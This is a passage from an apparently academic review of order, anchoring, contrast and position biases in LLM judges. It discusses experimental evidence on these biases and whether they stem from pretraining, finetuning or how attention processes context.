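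All the batches contained the same proposals, so this variation in strictness must come from the order of the proposals, randomness in the judge's answers, or both. Perhaps a few early verdicts made the later ones similarly strict or lenient, which would be a form of assimilation over the whole session. The statistical model includes the differences in strictness between batches but doesn't identify their cause.

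All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. Gemini's verdicts clearly depended only on the previous one. GPT-5.4-mini's also depended on the verdict three places back, and Haiku's depended on each of the last three, with effects of −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. If Haiku has a 50% chance of accepting a proposal after three rejections, it has a 15% chance of accepting it after three acceptances.

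Li and Ding simulated how Haiku's leniency toward the first proposal combines with its serial effect, counting only the most recent verdict. Each batch had six proposals, five of them equally good and one slightly better. For proposals of equal quality, the expected acceptance rate was 91% in first place, 42% in second place, and between 51% and 54% after that. The drop in second place comes largely from the acceptance just before it, though an experimenter who saw only these rates might attribute it to position bias.

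To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 more batches of the same proposals. For each judge, they used the model fitted to the original data to predict how often each combination of verdicts would occur one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, which were 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide. The model fitted to Gemini's verdicts used only the previous verdict, yet it also predicted the patterns two and three places apart.

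These checks support the model as a description of how verdicts follow one another, but they don't show that earlier verdicts cause the contrast. The model includes the current proposal's quality but not the previous one's, and a judge usually accepts a proposal because it is good. A negative β could therefore mean that the strength of the previous proposal, rather than the verdict on it, makes the next one look weak. Adding the previous proposal's quality to the model would help separate these explanations. The results also come from only one set of proposals and three inexpensive judges.

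### Separating earlier texts from earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of earlier texts from that of earlier verdicts by editing what the judge had already read or written. They used open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: finding harmful social media comments, grading students' short answers, and predicting the star ratings of reviews. Replacing the verdicts already written with verdicts from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7% to 23% of the decisions that followed. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%.

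So both the texts and the verdicts of earlier items affect later judgments, at least in small models. But replacing them can create odd combinations, such as a plainly wrong answer marked "correct", and some of the changes in judgment may be reactions to the mismatch. The figures also count changes in both directions, so they cannot distinguish assimilation from contrast.

Another comparison, by Xie and Alanwar, avoids mismatched verdicts. They kept certain items in their places and rearranged most of the others. The judge receives all 25 texts before it answers, so its first verdict can be affected by the order of the texts but not by earlier verdicts. The rearrangement changed 4.0% of decisions for items in first place and 9.9% to 11.8% for items in the later places they tested. The larger effect in later places is consistent with an influence of earlier verdicts, although items in first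 place could also be less sensitive for other reasons.

Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harm and short answers. As controls, the items were renamed or the instructions reworded, and the more disruptive of the two changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer decisions than new batches did. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

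One student was asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance and answered, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." Qwen3-4B marked this correct when grading it alone and in one of three random batches. In the other two batches, it marked the answer partially correct, once with a probability that rounded to 1.00. A high probability therefore doesn't mean that the model would give the same grade in a different batch.

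These shifts barely affect standard measures of accuracy because some scores rise while others fall, but many individual students would get a different mark. Xie and Alanwar measured how well the scores separated items that people had put in different classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Batching changed this measure by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Small shifts in score can also change a surprising number of decisions. Suppose an item's score is partly its own and partly due to its batch, and the judge accepts everything above the median. If the scores follow a normal distribution and batches account for a small share D of their total variance, two random batches will give an item different verdicts with a probability of about

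√(2D) / π

This is 4.5% when D is 1%, and the exact figure is 14.4% when D is 10%. Reducing the variance due to the batch tenfold therefore reduces the number of changed decisions only about threefold.

### The effect of any history at all

Grading items in a batch shifts some of a judge's decisions in a consistent direction, whatever the other items are. Xie and Alanwar compared the verdict a judge gave to each item alone with its majority verdict over 15 batches. On the harm and grading tasks, the two differed on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. They should match if the only problem were an unlucky mixture of neighbours, since that would average out over many random batches. The shift doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, since accuracy was similar.

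According to Xie and Alanwar, other researchers have found such differences. Hida and colleagues (2026) reported that 1% to 27% of screening decisions changed when a model processed items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. Matter and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 labelled speech as violent less often in larger batches.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier answers in a conversation affect later ones. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering yes or no to whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each version ten times.

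In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common answer after a history differed from the most common answer without one. Random variation probably explains only a small part of this, because in nearly 88% of the comparisons with enough readable answers, the model always gave the same answer without a history.

The direction of the changes is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. For histories with mostly "no" answers, it defines the score as the probability of "no" with the history minus the probability without it. The average score is −0.11, which by this definition means the models said "no" less often, but the paper describes it as a move toward "no". Other results in the paper fit the definition. In all ten runs without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment calling an idea the dumbest ever, but it approved the comment in all ten runs after mostly "no" answers. The probability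 of "yes" in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also rose after both kinds of one-sided history.

An earlier description of the project in its code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, calls the effect assimilation. Recomputing the direction from the published answers would show whether it is assimilation or contrast. For now, the study isn't good evidence for either.

However one reads the sign, the average shift was 13.5 percentage points on items the model had been most uncertain about and 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same answer. As with position bias, a fixed change in log-odds would produce the same pattern. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50, but in a separate test of token probabilities, the shift in Llama 3.2 3B was significantly larger after 50.

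Temkit also tested whether a long conversation alone shifts ratings, by giving two models 50 factual questions with answers instead of 50 evaluations with balanced verdicts. The average shift on 21 pieces of code fell from 30 to 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano, where it was no longer significant, and from 45 to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier evaluations, even though their verdicts were evenly split. This control covered only these two models and one task.

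### When later answers copy earlier ones

Some histories consist of worked examples that show the model how to do a task. A prompt might contain four film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fifth for the model to label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that the model favoured the label that was most common among the examples and the labels that came last. Both biases are forms of assimilation. If three of the four reviews were positive, the model was more likely to label the fifth positive too, and moving the single negative review to the end made "negative" more likely.

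As with suggested numbers, some of this influence can be reasonable. If the examples are a random sample of the reviews to be labelled, three positive reviews out of four are weak evidence that positive reviews are common. A model has no such reason to favour the last label when the order is arbitrary. Temkit cites later studies in which these biases persisted in models of different sizes, though very long lists of examples overcame some of them.

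A judge can also score several attributes of the same text in one answer. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, reported that earlier scores then influenced later ones, a form of anchoring. This effect is easy to overstate because a coherent summary is usually also fluent, so accurate scores for the two attributes would agree anyway. To show assimilation, where the second score moves toward the first, an experiment must change the first score without changing the summary, or compare the second score with one given on its own. Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score, which is better evidence that the scores are not independent but doesn't establish that they move toward each other.

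When a judge grades a batch of essays, earlier scores for other people's essays can help it interpret a vague rubric, but they are not evidence about the essay it is grading now. An earlier score for the same essay can contain information about that essay.

### Rating outcomes separately and together

Earlier items can shift a single rating or change how a judge uses the whole scale. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The answers show how a model maps amounts of money onto the scale, but they are not evidence that models have feelings.

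The researchers varied what the prompt contained besides the amount being rated. In the first condition, each amount had its own prompt with no other amounts in it. In the second, the prompt also contained the earlier amounts and the model's own ratings of them. In the third, the model rated all the amounts together in one list. The researchers tested nine post-trained models in the first condition, but only two, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in all three.

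Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a curve:

strength of the rating = scale × amount^ρ

If ρ is 1, the line is straight, and £10 gets ten times as strong a rating as £1. A smaller ρ means the rating depends less on the amount. The table gives the approximate range of ρ for each of the two models and, for a typical value in that range, how much stronger the rating of £10 would be than that of £1.

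| What the model could see | Range of ρ | Rating of £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| One amount at a time | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.5 times as strong |
| Earlier amounts and ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.8 times as strong |
| All amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 8.5 times as strong |

When the models saw only one amount, they often rated even a small win near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate a larger win higher. They spread their ratings out when they could compare amounts. A second experiment, which used percentage gains and losses on shares, gave the same ordering.

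Eight of the nine post-trained models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses when they rated each outcome separately. Rating all the amounts together removed this difference in GPT-5-nano and led Kimi K2.5 to give losses slightly stronger ratings than gains.

The result resembles contrast, because a small win gets a weaker rating relative to a large one when the model sees both. But the experiment didn't compare ratings of the same win after large outcomes and after small ones, as a test of threshold priming would. In the middle condition, the model could also see its earlier ratings, so the effect could reflect the amounts, the ratings or both. Each model's 30 runs in that condition varied widely, from nearly straight lines to curves that were almost flat beyond the smallest amounts.

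Neither way of rating is obviously the biased one, because there is no correct rating for a £2 win and a straight line isn't necessarily more accurate than a curve. For an LLM judge, the result means that grades from separate prompts may not be on the same scale as grades from a shared list, even if the rubric is identical.

### What seems to decide the direction

Contrast appears mostly when a judge rates different items on a common scale. All four models showed it in Chen and colleagues' shorter batches, as did the three judges of research proposals, and the money ratings also suggest it. Assimilation appears when earlier labels serve as examples to follow, and perhaps when several scores describe the same text. A plausible explanation is that models tend to compare different items with one another, imitate examples, and give one text similar scores because those scores share a subject.

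This pattern is tentative because it comes from comparing experiments that differ in their models, tasks and prompt formats. No experiment here varied the supposed cause while keeping everything else the same. Those other differences can matter, since Llama-2-70B's contrast effect disappeared when only the batch length changed. Li and Ding's judges may show effects in both directions, because each acceptance made the next one less likely, but verdicts within a batch were more alike than the proposals alone would explain.

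Findings about people don't predict the direction of the shift either. The professional examiners in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* showed assimilation over long runs of essays. Li and Ding's judges also worked through long runs, of 30 proposals at a time, but showed contrast between neighbouring verdicts.

The size of the effect is easier to predict than its direction. Xie and Alanwar's models were very good at separating positive from negative reviews, and placing the reviews in a new random batch changed 2.9% to 3.9% of those decisions. Choosing the exact number of stars was harder, and the star rating changed for 16% to 21% of the same reviews.

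## Where the effects come from: human text or the processing of context

A natural explanation for anchoring, ordering and contrast effects in language models is that models learn them from human text. Irrelevant context shifts people's judgments, and their writing records those judgments. A model that learns to predict this writing well should therefore show the same shifts.

The main alternative explanation is that the shifts come from how a model processes its prompt. The model may give earlier text too much weight even if its training text contains no anchored human estimates.

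### Testing the inheritance argument

People show these biases, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that their anchoring is weak or absent when the number is random or when nobody asks them to compare it with the answer. Owusu and Feldman's slot machine sentences meet both conditions. If models had copied the human pattern, their estimates should hardly have moved, but nearly all of the changes in the base models were toward the anchor. The inheritance argument wouldn't lead one to expect this, though the result doesn't refute it, because many of the shifts were small and an equally small human effect would be hard to detect.

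For contrast and assimilation, the argument makes no clear prediction, since the human studies disagree about the direction.

It is harder to show that human writing contains the biases. Anchoring is a difference between the estimate somebody gives after seeing one number and the estimate they would have given after seeing another, and a document usually contains only one of the two estimates. Often it doesn't contain the anchor either. A valuation report may put a clock at £380 without mentioning the asking price that influenced the valuer. A model can learn anchoring from human examples only if the anchor and the distorted estimate appear in the same text, in that order, and often enough for the model to learn the pattern. Records of haggling or online guessing games might contain such passages, but none of the studies discussed so far has measured how common they are.

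Models learn whatever helps them predict human text, and this need not be a human bias. If a report mentions a delivery time of 27 days, the number 27 is more likely than most numbers to appear again later, because the report is about that delivery. A model that raises the probability of recently mentioned numbers will predict such text better, even if the people who wrote it were immune to anchoring. The same tendency could pull the model's estimate toward an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine.

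Order effects could arise in a similar way. People often list the best option first. A model that learned this pattern might favour the first of two essays even when an experimenter had ordered them at random.

Training on human text may produce an effect that is not a copy of a human error, so evidence that an effect comes from this training is not enough to establish that it copies one.

### Exchanging the instruction data

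*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether biases come mainly from pretraining, which produces the base model, or from finetuning, which in this study meant further training on examples of instructions and good responses.

Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data and methods. OLMo's set of instructions, Tulu-2, consists of curated conversations, while T5's, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They finetuned each model on its own set and then on the other model's set, an exchange they call cross-tuning.

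They also repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the training examples. This gave 12 finetuned models. Without the repetitions, a difference between two models could have come from chance in training.

The researchers tested each model for 32 biases. Thirty of the tests, including one for anchoring, used Malberg and colleagues' pairs of prompts. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do.

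Changing the seed affected bias scores somewhat, and slightly more than it affected scores on a general knowledge test. Averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the models that the original developers had finetuned. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they leave most of the variation between biases unexplained.

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per bias. They grouped the points by pretrained model or by instruction set and checked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. They also calculated it using a separate score for each business scenario.

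| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction set | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by pretrained model works clearly better than grouping by instruction set, and about as well as the groups an algorithm found without using information about how the models were trained. This supports the conclusion that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction data. But even the best silhouette scores are low. Two models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than two with the same pretraining, so knowing a model's pretraining helps only a little in predicting its particular biases.

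The published scores for anchoring show the same tendency and the same uncertainty:

| Pretrained model | Instruction set | Anchoring scores with three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 |

The six T5 models have an average anchoring score of 0.17, and the six OLMo models average 0.06. The six models trained on Tulu-2 and the six trained on Flan both average 0.115. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on pretraining and not on the instruction dataset. The evidence for anchoring alone is suggestive at best, because a simple t-test on the T5 and OLMo scores gives a p-value of about 0.08, and one T5 model trained on Tulu-2 showed no anchoring while the other two showed the most.

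The method may also have favoured pretraining as the explanation. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned with LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This could limit how far finetuning can change a model. They partly answered this objection by testing six models that other groups had fully finetuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. These also grouped mainly by pretrained model.

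### When finetuning strengthens a bias

The conclusion seems to conflict with an earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2024), which found that instruction-tuned models often show stronger biases than the pretrained models they came from. If the biases come from pretraining, one might expect to see them before finetuning.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically, suggests how both results could be true. Finetuning made this bias visible, but the pretrained model determined its direction. For logically valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 before finetuning to 0.50 after the original developers' finetuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Among the cross-tuned models, all six T5 models had positive scores and all six OLMo models had negative ones, whichever instructions they had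 learned from.

Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining and that finetuning brings out. This fits the scores, but they inferred the bias from later behaviour and did not measure it in the pretrained models. A pretrained model might also score near zero because it doesn't understand the test format and answers almost at random. Finetuning would then reveal a bias simply by making the answers less random.

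Anchoring does not need instruction tuning to appear, since Owusu and Feldman found it in base models.

### What else pretraining includes

An effect that originates in pretraining could come from the human text or from the way the model processes context. OLMo and T5 differ in both training text and architecture. OLMo processes a prompt from left to right, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, while T5 has an encoder that lets every token in the prompt draw on every other token. If the way a model processes context causes anchoring, two such models could show different anchoring effects even if they had learned from identical text.

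Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are more alike, since both process prompts from left to right and are about the same size. Their results make it less likely that a large difference in architecture explains everything. The two models still differ in their training text and in smaller details of design and training, and the comparison covers only six finetuned models.

The random weights that pretraining starts from can also have a lasting effect. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that a network with random weights already strongly prefers certain next tokens, and that a weak but measurable part of this pattern survives training. The surviving pattern is distinctive enough to help identify which model a network came from. Two models trained on the same text from different starting weights might therefore have slightly different biases. Itzhak and colleagues could not detect this because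 they repeated only the finetuning with different seeds.

The direction of the biases is also hard to explain as simple inheritance from human text. The OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 had an average score of −0.55 for the endowment effect, the human tendency to overvalue things one already owns. The negative score is the reverse of the human bias, so whatever in pretraining caused it did not simply copy that bias.

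The most helpful experiment would be to pretrain the same model on different collections of text and then finetune each copy on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it because of the cost.

### How order enters the computation

The account based on context processing is most developed for position effects. It starts with attention, which moves information between tokens. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens that token can draw on, and better matches get higher scores. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of those tokens' values.

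In nearly all current models, attention is causal, which means a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models also need a position encoding, because the match between a query and a key would otherwise be the same at any distance. The most common type, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are.

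Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that these are the only two operations that treat a token differently depending on its position. They prove that if neither operation depended on the order of the documents, the output wouldn't either, and they use this result to construct a remedy.

Suppose a model compares essay X with essay Y, and X comes first. The model processes X without access to Y, but it can use X when processing Y, so its representation of Y may reflect how Y differs from X. Reversing the order reverses this asymmetry and changes how far each essay is from the end of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict.

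To test which positions causal attention and RoPE each favour, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position in the list. They compared the normal model with a version in which attention between documents was blocked. The results suggest that causal attention generally favours distant content, near the start of the prompt, while RoPE generally favours nearby content.

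### Why early tokens gain influence with depth

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why causal attention favours early tokens. Information from an early token reaches the end of the prompt by many routes. Later tokens attend to the early token directly, and also to other tokens that have already incorporated its information. Each additional layer adds more of these indirect routes.

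A prompt of four tokens is enough to show this. Assume that every token gives equal weight to itself and to each earlier token. After one layer, the last token contains an equal share of all four. At the second layer, it averages four representations that are already mixtures. The first is purely token 1, and token 1 makes up a half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The share of token 1 is therefore

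(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

The table gives the shares of all four tokens in the final representation of the last one.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old representation | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

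Wu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with unequal weights. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. The proof relies on the fact that softmax can make a weight very small but never zero, so earlier tokens always keep some influence on later ones. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. In the researchers' experiments, position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset the bias toward the start.

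This analysis covers attention alone, and it predicts that everything except the beginning eventually loses its influence. But real models often use information from both the beginning and the end of a prompt better than information from the middle. The analysis leaves out the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, so each token keeps part of its own earlier representation at every layer. In the last row of the table, where each layer keeps half of the old representation, the last token has the most influence, the first comes next, and the two in between have the least.

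In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in which causal attention, residual connections and position encoding compete, often producing a U-shaped profile of influence. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the predicted profiles agreed well with trained models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. But the theory uses values measured in trained models, so it cannot show whether the U shape exists before training.

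### A pattern that exists before training

Chowdhury looked for the U shape in models that had learned nothing. In a network with random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token gives roughly equal weight to everything it can draw on. The situation is the one in the four-token example, with many more tokens and layers. If α is the share that comes from attention, each layer computes

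new representation = (1 − α) × old representation + α × average of the representations so far

Chowdhury used this rule to derive how much influence each position should have on the last token, then compared the prediction with measurements from an untrained version of the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B on sequences of 2,048 tokens. To measure influence, Chowdhury calculated how strongly a tiny change at each position would alter the last token's final representation. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shaped profile.

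Removing RoPE from the untrained model made almost no difference, whereas Wang and colleagues found that RoPE favours nearby content in a trained model. These results are compatible because rotating random queries and keys leaves them random. Training relates queries to keys, and distance can then affect how well they match. Chowdhury therefore goes too far in suggesting that attempts to adjust position encodings misunderstand the problem, although elsewhere in the paper Chowdhury writes that such adjustments may be useful.

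Chowdhury also measured the fully trained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 text sequences from a question-answering data set. The broad U shape remained, but training had added sharp local peaks. When the sequences consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks appeared where one excerpt ended and the next began. The untrained network had no such peaks, so training had made influence depend on content as well as position.

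These results show that some parts of a prompt can influence a model more than others, even if the model has never learned from human text. Position effects can therefore be explained without a bias inherited from humans.

### Influence is not preference

The theories above concern influence, which differs from a preference for an option in a certain position. For example, if the first essay is poor and has a strong influence on the verdict, the judge may reject it more firmly. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measure of influence predicts how accurately a model retrieves information.

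The U shape also fits a comparison of two essays imperfectly. In the untrained network, only the last token has the advantage at the end, and in the four-token example, the token just before it has the least influence. A judging prompt usually ends with instructions or a marker that opens the model's reply, so the last token is not part of the second essay. By this calculation, an untrained network would give the first essay more influence than the second. Chowdhury finds that training spreads some of the last token's advantage back over earlier tokens, which might help the second essay, but that help would be a result of training.

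Architecture alone also cannot explain why current judges favour different positions, or why Perplexity Decider's preference reversed between tasks. Causal attention makes all of these biases possible, but what the models learned must help determine their direction.

Label bias needs another explanation, since a preference for the letter "B" can persist when the option moves. It may come from token preferences left over from the random starting weights, or from how often each letter appears in answer keys. *Transformers Are Born Biased* shows that preferences from the starting weights can survive training, but not that they cause the label biases seen in judges.

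### Following an anchor through the layers

For anchoring, researchers have tried to find where in a model the number takes effect. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. An activation is an internal value that the model computes for a token at a certain layer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save its activations.
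2. Run it again with random noise added to chosen tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities for the first token of the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation for one token at one layer.

If the last step brings the original probabilities back, the restored activation carried information that the answer depended on. The size of the effect is

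effect = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when they are identical.

In the compare-then-estimate test, restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect, but only in layers before the middle of the model. The subject of the final question generally had at least as large an effect. The model's reply to the comparison ("Higher" or "Lower") had hardly any effect, which is surprising because the estimate should be consistent with that reply. Irrelevant numbers also had some effect, mostly in the lower layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow.

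They compare it with a psychological theory called selective accessibility, in which considering an anchor makes information consistent with it easier to recall. The patching experiment doesn't test this comparison, because it measures which tokens mattered, not what information they made easier to recall.

The evidence for shallow anchoring is also limited. Huang and colleagues patched the model on only ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. They compared a normal run that included the anchor with a run on a garbled prompt, not with a run on a prompt that had no anchor. A token can matter in this comparison because the question makes less sense without it, even if the token doesn't pull the estimate toward any number.

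Another problem is that attention copies information between tokens. Once later tokens have taken in information from the noisy anchor, restoring the activation at the anchor's position no longer helps. The effect of restoring it would therefore fade after the early layers even if the anchor still influenced the computation at other tokens until the end.

### Pathways that carry an anchor

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, use a better comparison. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and gave each one nine possible answers, labelled with letters. One question has a correct answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. The prompt begins with an odd sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of X's of the same token length replaces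 the number. Everything else in the two prompts is the same, so a difference in the answers must come from the number.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one. To reduce label and position bias, they averaged the behavioural results over 20 random orders of the options and used four orders for the internal analysis. Their main measure is a difference between two logits:

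m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

If m is lower with the slot machine number than with the X's, the number has made the anchor option more likely relative to the correct answer. On average, m was lower with the number in every model, for both low and high anchors. The smallest drop was 0.12, in the base Llama model with low anchors, which makes the anchor option about 13% more likely relative to the correct one. The largest was 7.10, in the instruction-tuned Qwen model with high anchors, which makes it about 1,200 times more likely.

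The fall was larger after instruction tuning in both families, which fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning can strengthen biases. But the instruction-tuned models' estimates moved in the expected direction on fewer questions than the base models' estimates did.

As in Owusu and Feldman's earlier experiment, the anchor is among the options, so a tendency to repeat it could also lower m. But repetition can't fully explain the results, because when Owusu and colleagues reduced the number of options to two, the instruction-tuned Qwen model on average moved away from both the low and the high anchor. The effect evidently depends on the question's format, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to free answers.

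They then looked for the parts of each model that lower m. They treated the model as a network of components, such as attention heads, joined by pathways. For each pathway, they estimated how much it changes when the number replaces the X's and how much that change affects m. To check the ranking, they kept the highest-ranked pathways at their values from the control prompt and set all the others to their values from the anchored prompt. The recovery score is

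recovery = (m with the kept pathways − m when anchored) / (m in the control − m when anchored)

Suppose m is 2.0 in the control and 1.0 with the anchor. If keeping a set of pathways gives an m of 1.9, the recovery is 0.9, so these pathways account for nine tenths of the anchor's effect. A recovery above 1 means m exceeds its control value.

Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking pathways reached recoveries of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets and 0.36 to 0.71 for ranking whole components. Owusu and colleagues infer that anchoring depends on connections between components rather than on a few biased components. This is plausible, but pathways are also smaller than whole components, so it is easier to select only the useful ones.

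### Low anchors, high anchors and instruction tuning

Low and high anchors appear to act through many of the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of pathways for low anchors are also in the top 5% for high anchors. Owusu and colleagues then tested whether the pathways identified in one situation also work in another. The table gives the recovery from the top 5% of pathways. "Counterpart" means the instruction-tuned version of a base model, or the base version of an instruction-tuned one.

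| Model and anchor tested | Pathways from the same model and anchor | Pathways from the opposite anchor | Pathways from the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
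| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

With low anchors, pathways from the counterpart work poorly in three models and overshoot badly in the fourth. This supports the researchers' conclusion that instruction tuning changes which pathways matter most. With high anchors, the counterpart's pathways mostly work well, so the change is not general. The rankings are also noisy. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the pathways identified with high anchors recover twice as much of the low-anchor effect as those identified with low anchors. When the researchers averaged over sets of all sizes, recovery was at least 0.90 even with pathways from the counterpart, so instruction tuning seems to rearrange an existing mechanism rather than build a new one.

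The shared pathways may not be specific to anchoring. Both kinds of prompt require the model to process a number and compare it with a list of options, and a model might use the same pathways when the number is a helpful hint. Replacing the slot machine's number with a reliable measurement would test this. If the model used the same pathways for both numbers, anchoring would look like a useful ability applied to an irrelevant number.

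The study also qualifies the claim that anchoring is shallow. In the Llama models, the important pathways start mainly in the earlier layers, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model. In the Qwen models, they start mainly in the middle and later layers, so the early-layer result doesn't extend to all models. The two studies also measure different things, since Huang and colleagues restore activations at chosen tokens, while this study ranks the pathways between components.

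### What attribution to the prompt adds

*Anchors in the Machine* divides the prompt instead of the model. Each prompt has four parts: a scene such as a spinning wheel, a question that compares the answer with the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The study calculates the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for each of the 16 possible combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations without it.

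The contributions often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, a higher anchor usually raised the average estimate, but the anchor field usually contributed less when the anchor was high than when it was low. *Anchors in the Machine* takes such cases as evidence that anchoring doesn't necessarily come with a larger contribution from the anchor.

The mismatch could arise because the study averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 possible answers, which removes the information about direction. If a high anchor makes an answer of 70% more likely and an answer of 10% less likely, the two changes can cancel in the average while the estimate still rises. The high-anchor and low-anchor prompts differ only in the number, so the number must have caused the shift. Comparing its contributions to high answers with its contributions to low answers would give more information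 about how. The study makes no claim about mechanisms inside the models.

### How the explanations fit together

An effect can be both inherited from human text and produced by the processing of context. When a prompt changes a verdict, the weights stay fixed, so the immediate cause must lie in how the model processes the prompt. But training set nearly all of those weights, and it may have built a mechanism that the context then triggers. It is still unclear what in training built it. Candidates include human anchoring in the training text and the usefulness of recently mentioned numbers. The architecture may also make some mechanisms easier to learn than others.

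The architectural account of position bias is stronger because it specifies exactly where order enters the computation, and because positions have unequal influence even before training. Training is still needed to explain why one judge favours the first answer and another the second. The evidence can be explained without appealing to human primacy or recency effects.

Pretraining seems to affect anchoring more than the choice of instruction data does, and the circuit study shows that a limited set of pathways carries much of the effect. Neither result shows that models learned anchoring from human examples. A general tendency to reuse numbers from the context explains as much with fewer assumptions, and it also explains why models are influenced by slot machine numbers, which people often ignore. Human examples could still have contributed, particularly to anchoring on asking prices and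 opening offers, where written records of anchored judgments are most likely to exist.

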